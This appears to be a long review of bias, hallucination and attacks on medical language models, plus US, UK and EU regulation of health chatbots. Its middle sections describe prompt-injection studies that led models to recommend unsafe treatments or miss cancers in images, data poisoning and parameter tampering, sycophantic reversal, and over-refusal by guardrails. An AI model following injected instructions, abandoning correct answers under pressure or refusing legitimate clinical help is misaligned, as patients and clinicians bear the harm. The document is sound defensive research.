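A language model with a low hallucination rate may still treat patients unequally or be easy to manipulate. Both problems are older than language models but take a different form in them. The notes given to a language model often state the patient's race, which an X-ray classifier has to infer from the image. An attacker may also need only one misleading sentence to fool a language model, rather than the calculations needed to fool a classifier with invisible changes to pixels. In most of the new tests for both problems, researchers edit the text a model receives and compare its answers.

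### The identity-swap test

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same medical details but a different description of the patient. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns, which had no basis in clinical guidelines.

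The result of a swap test is an average over all the cases:

effect of a label = average of (recommendation with the label − recommendation without it)

Each recommendation counts as 1 if the model proposes, say, a scan, and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model proposes a scan in 300 of 1,000 cases when the notes do not mention income, and in 340 of the same cases when the notes call the patient wealthy. The rate is 4 percentage points higher with the label, and only the label or random variation between runs can explain the difference.

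A swap test gives a cleaner result than comparing accuracy between groups of real patients, because every group has identical cases. Researchers disagreed about the chest X-ray models partly because the groups of patients differed in age and in how common disease was. In a swap test, every group is also as large as the whole test set, so the tester does not have to find hundreds of ill patients from a small minority. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer either, because the test only measures whether the model's answers differ between groups.

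But a test that only swaps patients' group labels and compares the answers, without checking whether they are correct, cannot show which group received a wrong answer. If a model gives Black patients higher priority than White patients with the same symptoms, it may be overrating one group's urgency or underrating the other's. A model that gives everyone the same wrong answer would pass. The cost-predicting algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs would also pass, because it did not use race as an input. Swapping labels in a transcript would not reveal that the transcription software had invented more text for people with aphasia.

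The test also measures what a model recommends, which a clinician may not follow. The researchers planned to simulate longer conversations and pilot models in hospitals to measure their real-world effect, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York health system behind the study.

### Swap tests on newer models

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases, 32 labels and a version without a label. GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4o, and seemed worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in every case, whatever the patient's complaint, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

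The newest results come from dentistry and are much less dramatic. In March 2026, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*). Each X-ray came with the same short case history, and only the patient's stated race and sex varied. All three models showed some systematic differences by race, but none larger than 6% of one step on the rating scales. For example, Claude rated Black patients' prognosis 0.055 of a step worse than White patients', which is equivalent to moving about one patient in 18 from "good" to "fair".

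Many more individual answers changed than these averages suggest. GPT-5.4's rating of how invasive the treatment should be changed in 8.2% of comparisons when the researchers filled in race and sex. But it also changed for about 11% of the X-rays when they deleted two fields marked "Not stated", an edit that gives no information about the patient. Much of the variation therefore seems to be a reaction to any change in wording. A good swap test needs to include a meaningless edit as a control and measure the direction of the changes as well as their number.

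The same experiment shows that a good result on a swap test does not guarantee accurate diagnosis. Gemini named an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for 85.1% of the X-rays, GPT-5.4 for 83.8%, and Claude for 2.6%. Experts had marked an impacted tooth on 36% of the images, so by their reading Gemini's diagnosis was wrong at least 49% of the time. Saravi and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they describe the shifts as sensitivity to demographic cues rather than bias. The diagnosis would depend far more on which model a dentist chose than on the patient's demographic label.

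*Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* (2026) tested models that read messages from people with HIV and identify what might stop them taking their medicine. Adding descriptions of race and gender changed 18% of GPT-4.1's predictions and 19% of those from a model trained for the task. In the trained model, 65% of the changes were to "social situation", a category closely linked to stigma. The researchers think these changes may be reasonable because patients from different groups face different obstacles. But if the message does not mention stigma, the model is guessing from the patient's group. The guess does little harm if it leads a nurse to ask an extra question, but more if the nurse asks that question instead of one about side effects.

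The relevant labels also vary by country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models and found that their outputs varied with sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and less often with education. One of them, Qwen, more often suggested transferring uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

### Injected instructions in consultations

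Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks worked in simulated consultations with three lightweight models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

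The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which the injected text promoted an unsuitable treatment, ranging from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea. They ran each model through each scenario three times with the injection and three times without. The models made unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 consultations with the injection (94.4%) and four of 108 without it (3.7%). In 75 of the 108 injected consultations, the model was still giving the unsafe advice two turns later. All six failed attacks were against Claude 3 Haiku, and they included all three of its thalidomide consultations.

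The 108 consultations are repeats of only 12 scenarios, so the uncertainty is greater than it would be for 108 independent cases. In October 2025, the researchers also tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five attempts on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five successes in five attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 100%. The results establish that the flagship models were vulnerable, but five attempts per model are too few to rank them or predict how their successors would do.

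The study also assumed an attacker who can change a message between the patient and the model, for example through malicious software in the patient's browser. Such an attacker could probably alter the model's reply on the screen instead, which no improvement to the model would prevent. An instruction hidden in a document that the model reads, such as a referral letter, is a more serious danger because the attacker needs no access to anyone's computer.

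### Instructions hidden in medical images

Models that accept images can also read words in them. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected images, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides, from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. Some instructions were inside the images, in a form a person would probably overlook. The researchers made 594 attacks in total.

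| Share of cancers missed | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models read the hidden words correctly and follow them, whereas the classifiers attacked in 2018 misread the image. Training the models to ignore pixel noise would therefore not help. The attacker also needs no copy of the model and no mathematics.

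Clusmann and colleagues tried telling the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first answer, and combining the two. None of these defences worked for three of the four models. For the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. All four models date from 2024 and were poor at finding cancer even without an attack, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. The weakness is harder to dismiss because it comes from the way these models take instructions.

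### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text, or one word in 100,000, with medical misinformation, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Harmful answers to adversarial questions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

A hospital that compares models by benchmark scores would therefore not notice the poisoning. The manufacturer of a health product could not easily find it either without seeing the foundation model's training text. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's statements against a database of established medical relationships. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, and 81.3% of the statements it flagged were harmful. The 81.3% figure would be lower in ordinary use if harmful statements were rarer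 than in the test.

Someone who has the finished model can change it directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that researchers inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's parameters. They confirmed the effect with 1,025 false facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Most hospitals use a commercial model over the internet and cannot alter it, but those that download an open model need to be sure that nobody has tampered with it.

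### One invented detail in a patient's case

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases that each contained one invented medical detail. They counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the detail instead of questioning it. This happened in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers then added a cautionary instruction to the prompt. Omar and colleagues later ran a similar test on GPT-5, with and without a cautionary prompt.

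| Models that elaborated on the invented detail | Ordinary prompt | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models in the first study | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt and much better with a cautionary one. The two cautionary prompts may have differed, but the change was large enough that a result for the model alone can be a poor guide to a product built on it. Manufacturers add their own instructions, so a regulator would have to test the model with those in place. By contrast, Omar and colleagues reported in the first study that adjusting the models' "temperature", which controls how random their word choices are, made no significant difference.

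Tests like this are easy to score because the tester knows in advance what is false. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) used the same idea in orthodontics in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. Of their 100 questions, 45 named something that does not exist, so any substantial answer to those had to be unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan also graded the errors by severity.

It is unclear which kind of failure the planted detail reveals. If a model explains the significance of a blood test that does not exist, the explanation is false and therefore a hallucination. But if the model only repeats the test's name, its summary is faithful to the record. Software that compares the summary with the record would miss the error, and only a check against medical knowledge would catch it.

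Omar and colleagues call the planted details adversarial attacks. A tired doctor who mistypes the name of a drug would produce the same input without wanting a wrong answer, and so would a transcription error. The model cannot know the difference, and the same defence may work in each case. The intention still matters for estimating risk:

rate of harmful answers = share of cases with a false detail × share of those in which the model accepts it

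If one record in 200 contained such a mistake and the model accepted half of them, one answer in 400 would be wrong. An attacker can put a false detail in every record they alter, so the risk for those records depends only on how often the model accepts the detail, which a planted-detail test measures. To estimate the risk from ordinary mistakes, a hospital would also have to count how often they occur in its own records.

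A user who insists on a wrong answer raises the same problem. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a confident user contradicted the model's reading of a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Some models built for medicine did so in more than 95%, partly because they failed to follow instructions at all. Users who presented themselves as senior doctors had the most influence, but most senior doctors who disagree with a tool are not attacking it, and many are right.

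*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) tested deliberate deception and ordinary pressure on the same openly available models. A crude forged prescription swayed some of the models. Users who claimed no medical qualifications could also reverse answers within three turns just by pushing back. A guardrail that checks only for forged documents or hidden commands would miss these users.

### Whether one good result predicts another

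If bias, hallucination and adversarial vulnerability had a common cause, a regulator could save money by testing for only one of them. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best data on whether they do. The study tested 13 models in 15 languages with 28,800 items, covering hallucination, stereotypes, resistance to users' false beliefs and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules.

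The commercial models did well on most of the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was among the best at avoiding hallucinations and gender stereotypes and at resisting jailbreaks. But DeepSeek-R1 was the best at resisting users' false beliefs in widely used languages and the worst at resisting jailbreaks, of which it refused only 38%. The published scores for those languages give a rank correlation of about 0.5 between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding gender stereotypes, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between resisting jailbreaks and resisting false beliefs is about −0.1. With only 13 models, some of them closely related, even the 0.5 could be due to chance.

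In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) had AI agents rewrite medical questions to make 15 models fail. OpenAI's o4-mini was the hardest to push into a wrong answer on exam questions, and Anthropic's Claude models were the least affected by attempts to bias them. Models that reason step by step hallucinated slightly more often than the others (68.7% against 64.7%) but made fewer unsafe recommendations (12.2% against 14%). Which group does better on hallucination therefore depends on whether the tester counts all errors or only dangerous ones.

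The failure rates in that study are useful for comparing models, but a doctor asking ordinary questions would see far fewer errors. After the agents' changes, a typical model failed 94% of the exam questions it had first answered correctly, but the agents had up to five attempts at each question. If a single attempt had a 40% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time. Some changes also made the question harder, for example by asking for every wrong treatment instead of the right one. The hallucination test used questions that older models had always failed.

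A third comparison found that robust models were not always fair. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios. The paper reports that models built to withstand adversarial prompts were less consistent when the patient's demographic details changed, but it gives no figures for this. All the researchers work for John Snow Labs, a health AI company. GPT-5 was one of the models tested and also the initial judge of the answers.

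Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 had similar average scores, 0.973 and 0.979 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-5 never fell below 0.53. Clinicians who reviewed a tenth of the answers found that the automated judge scored sympathetic replies too highly when they left out an urgent safety step, and missed some cases in which a model changed its advice because of the patient's identity. Two tests scored by the same flawed judge can appear to agree because it missed failures in both.

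Larger models do not solve the problem either. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, they tended to accept less medical misinformation in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, but there were exceptions. Pan and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its hallucination rate. Medical training also has mixed effects. The medical models Pan and colleagues tested hallucinated slightly less than general ones (64% against 67%), but those Ghosh and colleagues tested hallucinated more than the commercial models and were easier to jailbreak.

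### Fixes that make another problem worse

A model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more safe ones. Clusmann and colleagues could not include Gemini 1.5 in their main experiment because its guardrails blocked radiology images. The block prevented hidden instructions from making the model miss a tumour on a scan, but it also prevented the model from finding one. An early version of SmartGuideline had a milder form of the same problem.

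The benchmark in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) has 1,100 high-risk medical questions. It measures how often a model gives unsafe content and how often it offers a safe alternative, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Someone who asks how many painkillers are dangerous to take at once may be in crisis or may be a worried parent, and a bare refusal helps neither.

A model warned about invented details may also reject real ones. To a model trained in 2024, a drug approved in 2025 looks much like a drug that does not exist. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with real new drugs, telling the models to decline if they did not recognize the name. The commercial models declined about 90% of the time or more. That is the right response for a model with no other information, but it makes the tool useless to a doctor whose patient takes the drug. An up-to-date drug reference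 would help the model both catch invented drugs and recognize new ones. Without one, a manufacturer that adds a cautionary prompt needs to test it on cases in which every detail is true, however unusual.

Refusals can also create bias if a model refuses more often for some patients than for others. GPT-5.4 declined to give a judgement in 2.7% of the dental assessments, and Saravi and colleagues found no difference in that rate by race or sex. Their check is easy to copy, but testers comparing accuracy commonly leave refusals out of the analysis and would miss such a gap.

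If a developer deletes race, sex and income from the notes to prevent bias, the model will pass any swap test that changes only those labels, because the versions it reads will be identical. But doctors need some of that information, and the patient's own words can reveal much of the rest. When Pan and colleagues' agents rewrote what patients said in another dialect, language or tone, 23.9% of the models' answers became biased, compared with 24.0% when the agents changed the patient's identity. The agents chose the changes most likely to work, so neither figure is typical of ordinary consultations. Deleting the labels would have prevented only the identity changes, and would have made bias caused by the rewording harder to find.

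## 2025 to 2026: health tools that reach users without a regulator's test

Many health tools built on language models never come before a regulator, so regulators can't ask for evidence about bias, hallucination or attacks. Some makers declare no medical purpose. Some products fall under an exemption for wellness or for software that supports clinicians, and in Britain the maker of a low-risk device can self-certify it. Outside researchers have therefore done much of the testing, often after people had started using the tools.

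### Software that advises clinicians

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the US definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

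The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

One of the FDA's examples is software that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. If the software analysed the image itself, the agency would still regulate it. The policy relies on the radiologist to catch errors in the draft. When radiologists at Radiology Partners edited drafts, they removed most of the errors but not all.

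The FDA still applies its device rules to software whose reasoning a clinician may not have time to review, such as software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. The agency also recommends that makers describe their data and disclose any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. This information could help a hospital spot bias, but the FDA does not check it before the product goes on sale. The criteria do not call for a hallucination rate or an attack test.

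Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. The law firm Covington (2026) thinks the FDA softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* calls the January changes a significant shift, and notes that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January. The government can still bring an exempt tool back under the device rules if it finds, after public comment, that the tool would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

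### Wellness products and chatbots for patients

The decision-support exemption does not cover software for patients. The FDA states that software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about a disease meets the definition of a device. A consumer chatbot can still avoid review if its maker declares a different purpose or the agency chooses not to act.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers the public's health questions, on 7 January 2026. The company said it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). FDA commissioner Marty Makary had just indicated that the agency would not pursue such products over individual errors. He told Fox News that "we're not going to outrun that lion", referring to tools that only supply information, such as ChatGPT (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He added that the FDA would guard against major safety concerns.

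In *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA says it does not intend to examine low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. The law excludes some of these products from the device rules. Others, such as an app that links healthy habits to a lower risk of diabetes, are covered, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. The agency could start enforcing the rules for this second group without a new law.

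The FDA decides whether a product is low-risk by asking whether it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. These questions are better suited to identifying the risk of physical injury than the risk of bad advice. The agency also warns that a product's inclusion under the policy does not show that it is safe or effective.

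The policy now covers some non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels, if they are meant only for wellness. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, but the manufacturer can do the testing itself, and the requirement does not mention skin tone. A medical oximeter would have to pass a comparison between skin-tone groups under the FDA's January 2025 draft, while a wellness watch that displays the same oxygen percentage would not.

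### How a scribe can become an adviser

In Britain, an ambient scribe can be a medical device and still reach clinics without an outside check. TORTUS, for example, did so as a self-declared Class I device. On 5 February 2026, the MHRA held a workshop on when such products become riskier. The MHRA's report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, records the participants' views, not the agency's policy.

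A scribe has to use some judgement to pick out what is clinically relevant for a note. Software that writes "chest pain when climbing stairs" is documenting what the patient said, but if it adds "possible angina, arrange a heart tracing", it is giving clinical advice, even if its maker never intended that. Updates can also add abilities that nobody tested when the company certified the product.

Participants thought that connecting TORTUS more closely to patients' records would make its errors more serious. They also described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians may stop checking the notes for errors as the scribe becomes more accurate.

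Products for the public have the same problem. Numan, a digital health company, offers an AI coach called Nu as a wellness tool and plans to have it explain users' blood tests. Participants thought Nu could become a medical device if it interpreted a person's results to manage a condition. They also distinguished "You may have this disease", which leaves the decision to the user, from "You have this disease". A developer could easily evade this distinction by instructing the model to add "may" to every diagnosis. The participants thought that a disclaimer was not enough and that whether a product counts as a medical device should depend on what it does.

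The participants also warned that if strict guardrails make a regulated tool refuse too many questions, patients may turn to a general chatbot that answers them. They proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, but did not explain how to enforce this on models available worldwide. They also worried that companies could present self-certification as a mark of quality, and suggested that the MHRA rethink how it registers Class I devices.

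### Half of emergencies, from four descriptions

The best-known independent test of a consumer tool is Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The team, at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 descriptions of patients and made 16 versions of each, varying race, sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Three doctors had independently set the right level of urgency. For half of the descriptions, they accepted only one answer:

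| Right advice | Descriptions | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In the other 51.6% of emergency responses, ChatGPT Health "under-triaged", meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. News reports widely repeated this figure, but it comes from only four descriptions, two of worsening asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The chatbot under-triaged in 28 of the 32 asthma responses (87.5%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses (15.6%).

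In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the rate from 51.6% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general, because the researchers did not choose the conditions to match how often people ask about them. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but missed some that were dangerous because of how the illness might progress.

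It also found that ChatGPT Health's suicide helpline banner was unreliable, appearing for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without test results but in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide.

The study was less informative about bias. The chatbot under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 percentage points against them. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this range is too wide to establish that the chatbot treats the groups equally.

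Reassurance from friends or family changed the advice more often. In cases where doctors accepted two levels of urgency, it raised the share of altered recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the new recommendations were still within the range the doctors accepted.

### The error rate depends on the form of the answer

The researchers made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations do not usually unfold that way. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already said that ordinary users would probably get worse results, because they leave out symptoms and misunderstand advice.

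A randomised study of chatbot users supports them on that point. The models gave accurate triage advice when tested on their own but were much less accurate when real people supplied the information, according to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*.

The effect of the format was still open to test. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six leading models. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they worked. They used the original wording and a version written as a patient might put it, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. For the four emergency descriptions, the results were:

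| Wording | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Written | 50.0% |

With the original wording and a letter, 48 responses included eight errors, all on one description of asthma that gave no measurements. ChatGPT Health's own answers to the four descriptions without the variations included one error.

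Written answers did worse partly because of the scoring. The models typically advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The scale has no level for "today", so the two language models judging the answers usually chose "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as an error. About 60% of all the written answers depended on information the patient had not given, such as a blood-sugar reading, but could have given in a real conversation.

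Letting models answer freely can also lower the error rate. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could write its own answer. GPT-5.2 recommended it four times when choosing an option and 25 times when writing its own answer.

This retest shows that the 51.6% is not a stable property of chatbots, but it did not include ChatGPT Health, so it can't rule out the problem there. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that the format may change the advice as well as its score. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed with some of the original study's labels, including its classification of the asthma case as an emergency. A regulator's test would need many more emergency cases, agreed labels, and scripted replies to the model's questions.

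Tests of other chatbots have also found missed emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems, 50 of them high-risk. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Because only 50 questions were high-risk, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 2% to 19%.

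A chatbot's stated confidence does not help identify these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23.

### 1,500 custom medical chatbots

Anyone can set up a custom chatbot on OpenAI's GPT Store by giving one of the company's models a name, instructions and extra tools. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) found 6,233 medical chatbots there in January 2026. They tested 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom.

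The paper's definition of hallucination includes incomplete or irrelevant answers, so it covers some omissions. The researchers gave each chatbot a scenario from a set of medical exam questions five times and scored the answers automatically. The average score for factual accuracy was 0.92 out of 1, but between 25% and 30% of the chatbots scored below 0.8, which the paper classes as low. That range is the share of chatbots with low scores, not the share of statements that were false. Exam questions are also much tidier than messages from worried patients.

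The medical chatbots' user ratings and conversation counts had almost no correlation with their accuracy. About 91% of the chatbots had no ratings.

The paper also reports that 49.8% of the chatbots broke OpenAI's usage policies, for example through names or descriptions that suggest medical authority. The rate was highest among the most popular chatbots, at 54.3%. But Ogundoyin and colleagues set the threshold for a violation with a clustering method, which divides any set of scores into groups, even if every chatbot complies. The 49.8% therefore depends on the threshold this method produced. A firmer finding is that 57% of 170 chatbots able to exchange data with outside services had no accessible privacy policy.

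In this study, "abuse" means misconduct by the people who build the chatbots. The study did not measure whether an outsider could manipulate the chatbots, and its main results do not compare groups of patients.

### Hospitals, private certifiers and US states

A hospital can test a tool itself before using it. This is the only substitute for a regulator's test that could cover all three failures, because the hospital can compare results across groups of its own patients, check a sample of notes against recordings and try injecting instructions. This testing takes staff, data and the vendor's cooperation, and many hospitals in California's inquiry had simply relied on the vendor's assurance about bias.

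In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It addresses bias most directly, by asking hospitals to assess whether a tool suits the patients they treat. Its advice on monitoring quality could also help reveal hallucinations, though it does not appear to set an acceptable rate. Its security advice mainly covers protecting patient data, which would not stop a tool from following a misleading instruction in a referral letter.

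URAC, a private American accreditation body, launched a certification programme in 2025 for organisations that develop or use health AI. Such programmes mostly examine an organisation's procedures, including those for managing bias and risk. A certificate may therefore show that a company has a process for handling hallucinations, but not how often its product produces them.

State laws mostly concern disclosure and the role of professionals. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label any clinical message that generative AI writes to a patient, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, and in August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. The California and Texas laws may reduce harm from hallucinations by encouraging human review. None of the three laws requires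 comparing results across patient groups or testing the AI against attacks. Utah, by contrast, has allowed AI to renew some prescriptions.

### Europe's duties move further away

The EU AI Act's duties on medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, appear to delay them until 2 August 2028.

The duties could also weaken. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk requirements would not apply directly to manufacturers. The Commission could then add similar requirements to the device rules. Until the new duties apply, notified bodies will keep checking devices under the existing medical device regulations.

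These dates matter little for a chatbot whose maker declares no medical purpose, because the high-risk duties for medical devices would not cover it. OpenAI initially excluded the EU, Switzerland and the UK from ChatGPT Health's release, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*.

### The argument over lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules point first to access. About 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health advice, according to OpenAI figures reported in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. Many have no doctor to ask at that moment. Girish Nadkarni, the triage study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real". Some uses are also fairly safe, such as explaining medical jargon and preparing questions for an appointment, both of which Lin lists in *Artificial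 Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post for family doctors.

Another argument is that review could be too slow to keep up with language models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. Companies replace their language models every few months, so a long review could leave patients with an older, less accurate model. For professional tools, supporters can add that a clinician reviews the output and can reject it.

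That last argument does not apply to a patient alone at home, who usually cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. It is also weaker for clinicians, who may check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. And a low error rate can still harm many people. If one in 1,000 of those 40 million daily users described an emergency and the chatbot under-triaged 5% of them, it would give 2,000 people a day advice that was not urgent enough. How many came to harm would depend on what they would have done without the chatbot.

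Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer health AI may need premarket safety evaluation like that for medical devices, and that developers should at least show it handles emergencies safely before wide release. Such a test need not take long, since their study appeared less than seven weeks after ChatGPT Health's launch. Some developers are already seeking the FDA's approval. In March 2026 the agency gave RecovryAI's generative tool for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which offers closer contact with reviewers and priority review but does not authorise the tool's sale.

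## 2025 to 2026: detecting the three failures after deployment

Hospitals and manufacturers can still look for bias, hallucination and vulnerability to attack after a health tool is released, even if nobody tested for them beforehand. Manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger legal duties to monitor their devices since June 2025. But MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) points out that the rules treat a change in performance as a distinct, detectable event, whereas some AI tools change gradually and in ways that are hard to see. Some manufacturers monitor little more than how often the software runs successfully, which doesn't show that its answers are right.

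### The evidence each failure requires

Finding bias requires linking each patient's outcome to the patient's skin tone, age or ethnicity. If a tool classifies a melanoma as a harmless mole, the mistake may emerge only months later, when a different hospital takes a biopsy. Patients the tool clears often have no further test, so missed disease is the hardest error to count. Participants in a March 2025 MHRA workshop also warned that hospitals' demographic data is often incomplete, so a change that affects one group can go unnoticed.

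For some diseases, not every patient gets a confirmed diagnosis against which to check an AI tool. Eye2Gene uses retinal scans to predict which gene is causing an inherited eye disease. Its developers judge it against genetic testing, which they say in the MHRA case studies is inconclusive in more than 40% of cases. They can therefore measure its accuracy only in the remaining patients. If inconclusive results are more common in some ethnic groups, the missing data will also hide bias.

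Hallucinations are quicker to find, because a reviewer can compare a note with the recording on the same day, without waiting to see how the patient fares. This requires keeping the recording, so a hospital that deletes its recordings to protect privacy cannot check later whether a patient mentioned an allergy. TORTUS, the ambient scribe, automatically scores each note as it writes and can send notes that fall below a set standard for review.

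To find an attack, a hospital needs logs of the tool's inputs, who supplied them, which version of the model processed them and what it produced. Someone also has to look for intent, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary mistake. A guardrail's log includes only the attacks that the guardrail recognised, so the hospital can't rely on it to find the ones that got through.

A random sample of outputs is unlikely to include the few that someone has manipulated. Investigators are more likely to find them by looking for patterns, such as the same odd sentence in several referral letters from one sender, or a dermatologist whose patients' borderline moles nearly always qualify for surgery.

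### Why incident reports miss most of these failures

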